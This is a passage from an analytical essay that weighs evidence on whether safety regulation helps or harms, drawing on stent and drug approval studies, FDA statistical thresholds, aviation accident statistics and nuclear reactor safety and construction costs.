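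A rival explanation is that companies hoping to sell in the United States market their products better. Grennan and Town checked this with the balloons used to widen arteries, which face similar requirements in the United States and Europe. Use of the balloons showed no such pattern of learning, which makes the marketing explanation less likely.

The next step was to put a value on the information. In their model, doctors dislike uncertainty about a stent's quality, and each source of evidence reduces it. If σ is the remaining uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, then

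1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + *E* + *aT*

where σ₀ is the uncertainty with no testing, *E* is the information from the trials the EU requires, and *a* is the information from each of *T* further months of American-style trials. The estimates were about 0.31 for σ₀, 18.8 for *E* and 1.6 for *a*. European testing cuts the uncertainty from 0.31 to 0.19. Another 12 months brings it to 0.14, and 12 more only to 0.12, so each extra month of trials teaches doctors less than the one before.

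Every extra month of trials also delays patients' access to a new stent and costs its maker about $1.6 million. Grennan and Town estimated the trial length that would maximise total surplus, which is the value of the stents to patients plus makers' profits, after costs. It was 16 months longer than the EU required if some makers would abandon trials because of the cost, and 17 months longer if none would. Moving to that length would have raised surplus in the EU by 4 to 6 per cent.

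They conclude that American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, and that the EU tested too little. The first conclusion depends on which delay is used. Drug-releasing stents reached the United States 17 months after the EU, which matches the optimum. The average delay for all stents was ten months. With the published standard errors, that is inside the 95 per cent range for one version of the model (8 to 24 months) but outside it for the other (13 to 21).

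The case against the EU is weaker once one counts what its doctors learned from American trials. The extra trial length that maximizes total surplus then falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain falls to between 1 and 3 per cent, though the lower figure could be zero. Grennan and Town estimate that, because the EU relied on American regulation, its surplus would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level.

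Applying the study's results to other products requires care, because if new stents had varied half as much in quality, hardly any extra testing would have been worthwhile. The study values stents by what specialist doctors chose to implant, which tracked results in clinical trials but is not the same as patients' health. And because both systems required evidence of safety, the study tests only the value of more evidence that a device works, not what would happen if nobody checked safety.

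### The drug lag

The strongest early evidence that approval rules do more harm than good came from drugs. The 1962 law required proof of effectiveness and gave the FDA control over clinical testing. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that companies introduced 41.5 wholly new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law, so the economist Peltzman forecast what would have happened in its absence. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. Projecting this relationship forward gave 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 lower, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the law. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing effective drugs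 than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

The forecast rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In Peltzman's model, market conditions explain that earlier fall, and the model predicts a recovery that did not happen. A forecast that assumed the industry was running out of easy discoveries would predict no recovery.

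The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. A worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, so this relative fall of 54 per cent suggests that the law caused much of the American decline. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also dropped drugs that weren't worth testing for the American market. But Britain tightened its own checks after thalidomide, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the American law. Critics of the FDA came to use the term "drug lag" for the resulting wait for medicines already on sale abroad.

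A law that leaves fewer drugs on the market could still be worthwhile if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman judged drugs' value partly by what doctors prescribed, but the law's supporters believed exaggerated advertising was misleading doctors. He reached the same conclusion using expert ratings of drugs, which largely answers this objection, though he did not count effects on safety in that paper. Grennan and Town's stent results also suggest the opposite conclusion, although they note that they studied a different product in a different period. Both findings could be right, since a rule could do more harm than good when it stops companies from developing drugs, yet be worthwhile when products keep coming and doctors can't otherwise tell them apart.

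Hooper and Henderson, two more recent critics, argue in an essay excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that the 1962 law has led to six decades of lost lives and would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. They are right that the older safety law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, so the episode doesn't justify requiring proof of effectiveness. Some of the American victims were born after doctors gave their mothers experimental samples, though, which supports the 1962 law's new controls on clinical testing. Peltzman's figures measure the value of drugs to buyers, so estimating deaths from them requires guessing what the missing drugs would have done.

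The lag did not last. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, and the agency now often approves new drugs before its European counterpart does.

### How strict should the threshold be?

Drug trials conventionally limit the chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work by luck to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat argue that this threshold should depend on how much it harms patients to approve an ineffective drug or reject an effective one. They calculate that the best threshold is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

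An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work and 50 are useless and have side effects. Each trial is large enough to give an effective drug an 80 per cent chance of passing at the usual threshold. Better evidence corrects the FDA's mistakes after two years, and 10,000 patients would take each drug in that time. A useless drug seriously harms 1 in 50 of them. An effective drug prevents serious harm to 1 in 50 if the disease is severe, and 1 in 500 if it is mild.

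| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Patients harmed | Effective drugs rejected | Patients who miss out, severe disease | Patients who miss out, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 645 | 65 |
| 2.5% | 1.25 | 250 | 10 | 2,005 | 201 |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 50 | 20.6 | 4,113 | 411 |

Tightening the threshold from 10 to 2.5 per cent spares 750 patients from harmful drugs. If the disease is severe, it also delays help for 1,360 patients, so the stricter rule does more harm than good. If the disease is mild, it delays help for only 136, so the stricter rule is clearly worthwhile.

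A larger trial can reduce both errors. If the trials doubled in size, the 2.5 per cent threshold would reject about one effective drug instead of ten, and only 228 patients with the severe disease would miss out because of a rejection. But larger trials take longer to recruit, so about 49 effective drugs would arrive late. Each month of delay would deprive roughly 400 patients of the benefit, so the larger trials would be worth running only if they added less than four and a half months.

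Isakov and colleagues use real disease data, whereas the example uses invented figures. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier working paper, sets out the method. The method scores the severity of a disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and years lived with disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The harm from a useless drug scores 0.07 for every disease. The best threshold was looser than 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases they studied and stricter for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

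The model's weak point is that it sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug equal to the whole severity of the disease, as though the drug would have cured every patient. Few drugs for pancreatic cancer come close to that. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the disease's burden, the same formulas would give a best threshold of about 3.5 per cent instead of 28, not far from the conventional one. The corrected model still supports accepting more risk for deadlier diseases, but not a threshold as high as 28 per cent.

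The model's result also depends on its assumption that half of all tested drugs work, since a lower share would call for a stricter threshold. It depends too on using one side-effect score for all drugs, although a cancer drug may be far more toxic than a blood pressure pill. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on drugs that don't work.

In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the draft's treatment of that prior knowledge as information from before the study rather than subjective belief. Such methods could replace the assumption of even odds with evidence from earlier trials, but they would not settle how many delayed benefits are worth one avoided harm.

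### Faster reviews and later checks

Researchers can also study caution through deadlines and early approvals, which change how quickly the same agency decides. Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, cite studies that link faster approvals to more safety problems after drugs go on sale. That link alone is weak evidence that speed causes the problems, because regulators hurry drugs for serious illnesses, and those drugs may be riskier anyway.

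Review deadlines allow a cleaner comparison, since drugs approved just before and just after a deadline may differ mainly in the pressure on their reviewers. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared American drugs this way and found more safety withdrawals and more new severe warnings among those approved in the last two months before a deadline. The FDA disputed their data, and because withdrawals are rare, reclassifying a few drugs can change such estimates considerably.

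Withdrawals of approved drugs are rare. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, reports that Canada eventually withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs it approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2 per cent, almost all for safety reasons. He compares this with 2.9 per cent in an American study and 5.5 per cent in a European one, but the studies covered different years and each counted only 16 to 22 withdrawals, so the figures can't be used to rank the three regulators. Half of the Canadian withdrawals took more than three and a half years. The painkiller Vioxx was the country's tenth most prescribed medicine the year before it came off the market.

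Since 1992 the FDA's accelerated approval program has allowed some drugs for serious conditions onto the market before their benefit is confirmed. Approval rests on a stand-in measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, and the company must confirm the benefit later. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) traced all 57 such approvals outside cancer up to May 2018. By January 2022 the FDA had converted 43 of them (75 per cent) to regular approval, after a median of about four and a half years.

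That is a fairly good record, though it probably makes the programme look better than it was. HIV drugs made up 40 per cent of the approvals, and three-quarters of their confirmatory trials again relied on laboratory measurements. Nine confirmatory trials failed to show a benefit, and companies did not publish five of them. The FDA withdrew only one approval because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after granting it.

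The record for cancer drugs is more disputed. Omae and colleagues describe an FDA review of 93 accelerated cancer approvals, which concluded that later trials had confirmed a benefit for most of the drugs, and another study, which found that few had been shown to lengthen life. Both findings can be true, because a trial may confirm that a drug slows a tumour without showing that patients live longer. The FDA granted bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed the disease's progress. It withdrew the approval in 2011, after later trials found more toxic effects and no gain in survival.

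Some confirmatory trials run late partly because a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and gave the agency a faster way to withdraw that approval.

Companies do keep studying their drugs without being told to, but often to explore new uses, which could bring new sales. Skydel and colleagues looked at 37 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 without asking for new clinical studies. The companies ran 600 further trials. Only 12 per cent were solely about the originally approved use, and most explored new ones.

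Better monitoring of products after they go on sale would be valuable if regulators could make it work. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing measurable about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically collected the results. If ordinary use had taught them as much as a trial, at no extra cost, trials beyond the EU's requirements would have been unnecessary, and total surplus would have risen by as much as 18 per cent.

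The EU has since moved towards requiring more evidence both before and after devices go on sale. It rewrote its device rules in 2017, following the scandal over the French PIP breast implants, and the new rules took effect in 2021. Notified bodies could not recertify existing devices fast enough, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules again to simplify them. Many devices on sale in 2026 still have certificates from the old system, so it is too early to compare safety before and after the change. The data may also not be good enough for that comparison. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found very little evidence on European approvals, because so little of the information is public.

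## Accident statistics in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year and can hardly hide a fatal crash, so aviation has a fuller record of its disasters than most hazardous industries. Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from outside oversight, because aircraft, airlines and regulators all changed at the same time. Nuclear reactors have so few severe accidents that researchers count lesser events instead.

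### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measure risk as passenger deaths per boarding, which is the chance that a passenger will die on the journey. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their worldwide estimates, which include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
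| 1978–87 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 per cent a year, or roughly half each decade.

Deaths in airline accidents vary widely from year to year. In 2017 accidents killed seven of the four billion passengers on scheduled flights, according to Barnett (2019) in *Airline Safety*. In 2025 they killed 387 people, 260 of them in one crash. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, puts the 2025 rate at 78 deaths per billion passengers. Deaths rose that year even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 because it includes more kinds of flight.

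Five-year averages, which are steadier, raise some doubt about whether safety is still improving. IATA reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. But it also calculates fatality risk, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a five-year average fatality risk of 0.21 per million flights in 2012–16 and 0.12 in both 2016–20 and 2021–25. A handful of crashes could explain the pause, so it is too early to say progress has stopped.

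Barnett and Reig Torra also sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, the EU, China, Brazil and India, the risk in 2018–22 was about 1 death per 80 million boardings. In the remaining countries it was 36.5 times the risk in the safest group, or about 1 in 2.2 million, which was roughly the world average around 2000. Barnett had earlier found that even the riskier regions were safer than the leading countries had been a few decades before, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020).

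These group figures need careful interpretation. The two safer groups had only one major crash in the period, in China in 2022, and without it their risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, more than twice the passenger deaths in the two safer groups combined, so they must belong to the riskier countries' total. But an American regulator had certified the aircraft, so a country's accident rate partly reflects other countries' oversight.

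### Rival explanations

Barnett credits the improvement to a mixture of collision-avoidance equipment, training and the work of regulators and accident investigators, but his paper with Reig Torra mostly measures the trend rather than explaining it. Airlines also have a commercial reason to avoid crashes. Since all of these influences grew over the same decades, we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

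The clearest evidence that technology improved safety concerns crashes in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. Terrain warning systems sound an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. As of early 2009, no aircraft with a working system had ever crashed in this way, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), a non-profit. Such crashes made up about a fifth of the fatality risk on US airlines from 1987 to 2000, so the systems could plausibly explain a noticeable part of the later improvement. But the FAA required airliners to carry them by 2005, and we don't know how many airlines would have bought them anyway, so the regulator may also deserve credit.

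Two studies of US airlines agree that financial pressure affects safety but disagree about which airlines are most at risk. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. This suggests that the wish to avoid a crash does not fully protect passengers when money is short. A later study by Madsen of Brigham Young University covered 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News reports that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, and less likely when they were far above or below it. A regulator that watched only the airlines losing money could therefore miss some of the dangerous ones.

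### Deregulation in 1978

From 1938 to 1978, American airlines needed the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval for their routes and fares. By the end of that period the FAA was regulating safety separately, as the Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* explains. Congress then deregulated routes and fares but kept the safety rules. Many people feared that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training.

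Accident data through 1986 did not support this. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety after deregulation and weak evidence of an improvement relative to the earlier trend. Rose extended the downward trend in accident rates from 1955 to 1977, and the rates after 1978 were close to that line or slightly below it. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favoured deregulation, cites her result and reports that its author also looked for a harmful effect on deaths and found none.

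As with Peltzman's forecast of new drugs, extending the old trend may not show what would have happened without the change in policy. If safety was about to improve faster anyway, perhaps because of better aircraft, deregulation could have done some harm and still left the accident rate on the old trend line. The finding is evidence against the argument that passengers needed high, protected fares to pay for safety. It is much weaker evidence about whether they needed safety regulation, because the FAA kept its rules, its inspectors and its power to ground an airline.

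The effect of deregulation on safety also depends on which travellers are counted. Rose (1992), in *Fear of Flying?*, asks how it affected travellers as a whole. Lower fares persuade some people to fly instead of driving, and driving is more dangerous per mile, so cheap tickets could save lives even if they made airlines slightly less safe.

### Do airlines and countries that pass audits crash less?

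If regulation prevents crashes, countries with better regulators should have fewer of them, other things being equal. ICAO audits national aviation authorities by reviewing their laws, inspectors and technical expertise and checking whether they resolve the safety problems they find. The average score reached 69 per cent in 2025. ICAO says strong oversight helps prevent accidents, but its announcement does not compare countries' scores with their accident rates.

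Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because countries that can afford good inspectors can also afford newer aircraft and better runways. Tracking accidents in one country as its score improved would be a fairer test, but most countries have too few flights. African airlines averaged 9.4 accidents per million flights in 2021–25, the highest rate of any region. At that rate, a hypothetical country with 20,000 flights a year would have about one accident every five years, so a decade of better oversight might reduce the count from two accidents to one.

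The accident record of airlines banned by the EU is no easier to interpret. Dagens PS's *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag*, a Swedish news report, counts at least 31 fatal accidents since 2016 among the 154 airlines now on the EU's list. Nearly half were in Nepal, where most of the victims were in helicopters and small aircraft in the mountains. Of the six airlines the EU has banned outright for their own serious safety failings, only one had a fatal accident in that time. Without the number of flights, neither figure shows whether the EU banned the right airlines.

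In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for the rest. However, the unaudited airlines mainly fly turboprops, which have more accidents than jets. IATA does not publish a full breakdown by aircraft type for audited and unaudited airlines, but it does for its members, who must pass the audit if they are eligible.

| Accidents per million flights, 2021–25 | All airlines | IATA members |
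|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Turboprops | 3.70 | 1.16 |
| Both | 1.27 | 0.80 |

The members do better with both jets and turboprops, so the difference in fleets can't be the whole explanation. The gap is modest for jets and threefold for turboprops, but members may also fly their turboprops in richer countries and to better airports. Airlines that volunteer for an audit were also probably more careful to begin with. The figures are therefore consistent both with audits working and with safe airlines joining IATA.

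Mark Searle, IATA's safety director, argued in October 2026 that the next large improvement in safety would come from applying and overseeing existing standards consistently, not from writing more, according to Cyprus Mail's *Rising satellite interference highlights need for tech backup in air travel* (2026). IATA is an airline association and has an interest in fewer new rules, but the differences between regions make it plausible that uneven enforcement causes more deaths than missing standards do.

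### How aviation learns from its mistakes

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board has been separate from the FAA since 1967 and left the Department of Transportation in 1975. The separation matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash. Investigators recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and interview witnesses, and the board publishes the probable cause and its recommendations. It can't write rules or fine anyone. The FAA has to reply to each recommendation but may reject it, and people suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence.

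An international convention obliges other countries to investigate accidents too, but many do it badly. IATA found that they completed only 63 per cent of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires. In Africa, the region with the most accidents per flight, the figure was 19 per cent, so less is learned from each accident there.

Reports of near misses can reveal hazards before they cause a fatal crash. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain and told their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, is meant to pass on such warnings. A pilot or controller sends a report to NASA, whose analysts remove the names and alert others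 to the hazard. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

The FAA began adding similar programmes in the late 1990s. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew who landed on a taxiway in 2017, at an airport with no control tower. They reported it themselves and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew who expected punishment might have kept quiet, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

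Airliners also record their speed, height and many other measurements, and some problems become visible only when analysts combine recordings from many airlines. A programme launched in October 2007 combines these recordings with voluntary reports and government data. By 2018 its members accounted for 99 per cent of US commercial airline operations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the analysts study how the whole system operates and do not compare individual airlines or crews, which presumably makes airlines more willing to take part. The Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an agreement under which accident investigators can also ask to use the data, but only when a US airline has had an accident in the United States.

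The terrain warning system is an example of how pooling data can help. Pilots' reports showed that the alarm sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that crews were starting to disregard it. Analysts used the pooled data to find what set off the false alarms, and the industry adopted two changes. Reported false alarms then fell. An accident investigator would probably have found the problem only after a crew had ignored a real warning.

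But reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Critics said that the FAA had failed to act on years of data about close calls. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Reorg Puts AAM, Drones and BVLOS Under “Advanced Aviation Technologies” Office* cites a Reuters report that the agency's reorganisation a year later was partly a response. When the FAA (2026) announced the reorganisation, it acknowledged that separate offices had been keeping their own safety measures.

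### The 73 per cent claim

The most precise claim for shared learning comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group of US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions. The group formed in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months. A White House commission had set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. AeroSafety World (2007) reported that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73 per cent.

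The team's method started from past crashes. For each type of accident, specialists worked through detailed investigation reports, listed what had gone wrong and proposed remedies. They scored each remedy for how well it would have worked and whether airlines could afford it and put it into practice. FAA slides count 752 proposals, which the team narrowed to 46 measures, including new training, procedures and cockpit equipment. Analysts then estimated how much the measures would have reduced the risk of each past accident. If *w* is the share of people on board who died in an accident, and *e* is the estimated chance that the measures now in place would have prevented it, then

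claimed reduction = Σ(*w* × *e*) / Σ*w*

where Σ means adding up over all the accidents. An accident that killed everyone on board counts as 1, and one that killed half counts as 0.5. By this measure, the 77 US accidents from 1987 to 2000 were equivalent to the loss of 43.9 full aircraft, according to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*. A reduction of 73 per cent therefore means that the analysts thought their measures would have prevented the equivalent of about 32 of those losses.

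This is an estimate of what the measures should achieve, not a count of crashes after airlines adopted them. The FAA slides had already given 73 per cent as a projection for 2007. The people who chose the measures also belonged to the group that scored them, and an FAA analyst who had taken part wrote the AeroSafety World article. The team put the cost of the measures at $540 million and the savings at over $670 million a year, but the savings figure is based on the same estimates.

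The safety record improved about as much as the team predicted. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents in 23 years, with losses equivalent to 13.9 full aircraft. Losses fell from 3.1 full aircraft a year to 0.6, about 80 per cent, before allowing for changes in the number of flights. The number of accidents fell by only half, so most of the improvement came from accidents becoming less deadly. The average share of people killed dropped from 57 to 21 per cent, which fits the team's decision to concentrate on the deadliest types of crash, such as loss of control in flight.

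The choice of measure also matters. The team first set its goal in terms of the rate of fatal accidents but later switched to fatality risk, which gives more credit for preventing the worst crashes. Fatality risk is a sensible measure, but the switch makes it harder to judge how well the team did against its original goal.

Bad luck before 1997 explains little of the improvement. Thirteen fatal accidents in 30 months is about 5.2 a year, while the average from 1987 to 2000 was 4.4, so a return to that average would have cut the rate by only about 15 per cent. New technology is a more plausible alternative explanation. The FAA reports an 83 per cent fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. Some of the team's measures involved getting airlines to use new technology, so adding separate shares for the team and for technology would count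 some prevented crashes twice.

### Reactors sold to private operators

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale electricity markets. The utilities had been able to recover their costs through regulated prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to oversee all the reactors, so the sales, like airline deregulation, tested how commercial pressure affects safety under existing safety rules.

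Meltdowns are too rare for ten years of data to have settled the argument, but emergency shutdowns are much more common. If each group had 50 reactors and each reactor averaged one shutdown a year (invented figures), a rate one-fifth lower in one group would mean 400 shutdowns over ten years instead of 500, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This method removes influences that affected both groups equally, such as pressure from the operators' own inspectorate. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold plants relative to the others. The individual estimates were imprecise, but the sold plants were generating more electricity, which might have been expected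 to expose them to more faults.

In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because an unplanned shutdown now cost them a lot of revenue. Utilities that could pass on their costs would have lost less from a shutdown.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), a later reanalysis, greatly weakened the evidence for an improvement. It corrected what it describes as problems in the data and methods of such studies, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. An improvement that depends on two years could easily be a coincidence. But the reanalysis does not show that the sales made reactors more dangerous, so the critics' prediction still lacks support.

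### What emergency shutdowns can miss

In an emergency shutdown, control rods stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, however, so the plant must go on cooling it. Many accident sequences begin with a fault that causes a shutdown and become disasters only if the cooling then fails. For those sequences, the rate of meltdowns is roughly

*M* = *f* × *q*

where *f* is how often such faults occur and *q* is the chance that the cooling fails afterwards. Counting shutdowns measures *f* but not *q*. If better maintenance of the turbines cut shutdowns by a fifth while neglected backup pumps became twice as likely to fail, the count would improve and the risk of a meltdown would rise by 60 per cent. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. Three of them melted down because the tsunami then knocked out the power for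 cooling.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Risk Indicators and Their Link* (1991) proposes using incidents as warning signs because airliners have a margin of safety that lets them survive single failures. But a count of survived failures does not measure how much of the margin remains. The count also depends on people reporting the failures. *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* notes that the number of reported near misses varies greatly with the reporting system, so an airline that encourages honest reports can look more dangerous than one that punishes them.

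Shutdowns are harder to hide than near misses, but operators can still influence the count. Shutting down is often the safe response to a fault. An owner who loses money whenever the reactor stops has a reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to keep the reactor running when a fault should stop it. Either would reduce the number of shutdowns. Data on fires and radiation exposure help to check the result because these are harms in themselves, but the number of enforcement actions also depends on how strict the inspectors are.

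Hausman acknowledges that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly and that she assumes it rises and falls with the less serious events. She also warns that her explanation depends on a strong regulator. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so their own losses would not give them enough reason to prevent one. The threat that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will close an unsafe plant makes poor safety expensive long before a disaster, and that threat remained after the sales.

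## Estimates of what nuclear regulation cost

Regulators can also do harm by refusing or closing a reactor. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that safety rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal instead, and that the pollution killed more people than the rules saved. Opponents of AI regulation often cite this case, which, like the drug lag, concerns false rejections.

The argument that nuclear safety rules caused more deaths than they prevented depends on three claims. The rules must have raised costs a lot, the extra cost must have stopped utilities from building reactors, and the dirtier plants that ran instead must have killed more people than the prevented accidents would have. There is good evidence that fossil fuels kill many people when they replace nuclear power. The evidence on construction costs is mixed, and the evidence on how many reactors regulation prevented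 is weak.

### How much did safety rules add to construction costs?

American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design usually did not lower costs, and for three of the four most-built designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

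The researchers then split the cost of a typical Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the cost increase. IFP, a think tank, links this to regulation, which made plants harder to build. That is plausible, but 72 per cent is not the share that regulation caused. In 1988 the compilers of the government's cost database blamed new safety rules, rework, constant design changes and low morale, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

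Eash-Gates and colleagues attempted such a division only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident. In simplified form, they modelled the cost of each part of the building as

cost = *V* × (*p* + *w*/*v*)

where *V* is the volume of the structure, *p* is the price of the materials in each cubic metre, *w* is the hourly wage and *v* is the volume that one worker installs in an hour. If *v* halves, the labour cost doubles. Between 1976 and 1987 the design did not change, but *v* fell by 40 per cent for steel and 50 per cent for concrete.

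The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, and about 30 per cent to research and development. That leaves about 40 per cent for losses of productivity that the rules did not directly cause, such as those from missing tools and poor morale.

The 30 per cent attributed to safety interruptions may understate the effect of safety requirements. The research category includes a steel shell five times thicker than before, which Westinghouse adopted along with a cooling system that depends less on operators in an emergency. Constant rule changes may also have damaged morale. But the figure may be too high for the plant as a whole, because the containment is the plant's largest safety structure and its direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of the total. The 30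 per cent is also a share of the increase, not the final cost, so if the cost had exactly doubled, removing that share would have made the building 15 per cent cheaper.

Poor management wasted a lot of labour. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. But the timing of the sharpest fall in productivity supports the critics of regulation. It came between 1979 and 1980, just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the NRC was demanding more documentation.

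### Costs and lost output in other countries

Costs rose much less in some other countries. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compiled construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that the steep American increase was unusual and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Pielke goes further in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* and argues that the American increase reflected policy choices.

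In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that South Korea was the only country where costs appeared to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from its nuclear utility and were not independently audited. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and labour costs. Some of the other declines came from small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, which are a poor guide to the cost of later plants.

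Their main objection is that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had gone up in a single night. If a company spends an overnight cost *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at rate *r*, the full cost is

*C* × (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

Overnight costs exclude interest during construction, so they omit much of the cost that a slow regulator or a slow builder could add. In a hypothetical example, a $5 billion plant financed at 8 per cent interest would cost $6.4 billion if it took six years to build and $8.4 billion if it took twelve.

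Neither side's data isolate the effect of regulation. South Korea differs from the United States in how its industry is organized as well as in its rules, because a single utility designs, builds, owns and runs all its reactors. The variation within the United States may be more informative. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the researchers worked, notes that costs and building times varied widely among the later American plants. One Florida reactor took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The same federal regulator oversaw all these plants, so its rules can't fully explain the variation, though they may have hurt badly run projects most.

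Regulation can also be expensive after a reactor opens, if the owner has to shut it for inspections and repairs. In the early 1980s, German pressurised water reactors produced 77 per cent of their maximum output and American ones 58 per cent. American utilities blamed regulation for a large part of their lost output, while German ones hardly mentioned it.

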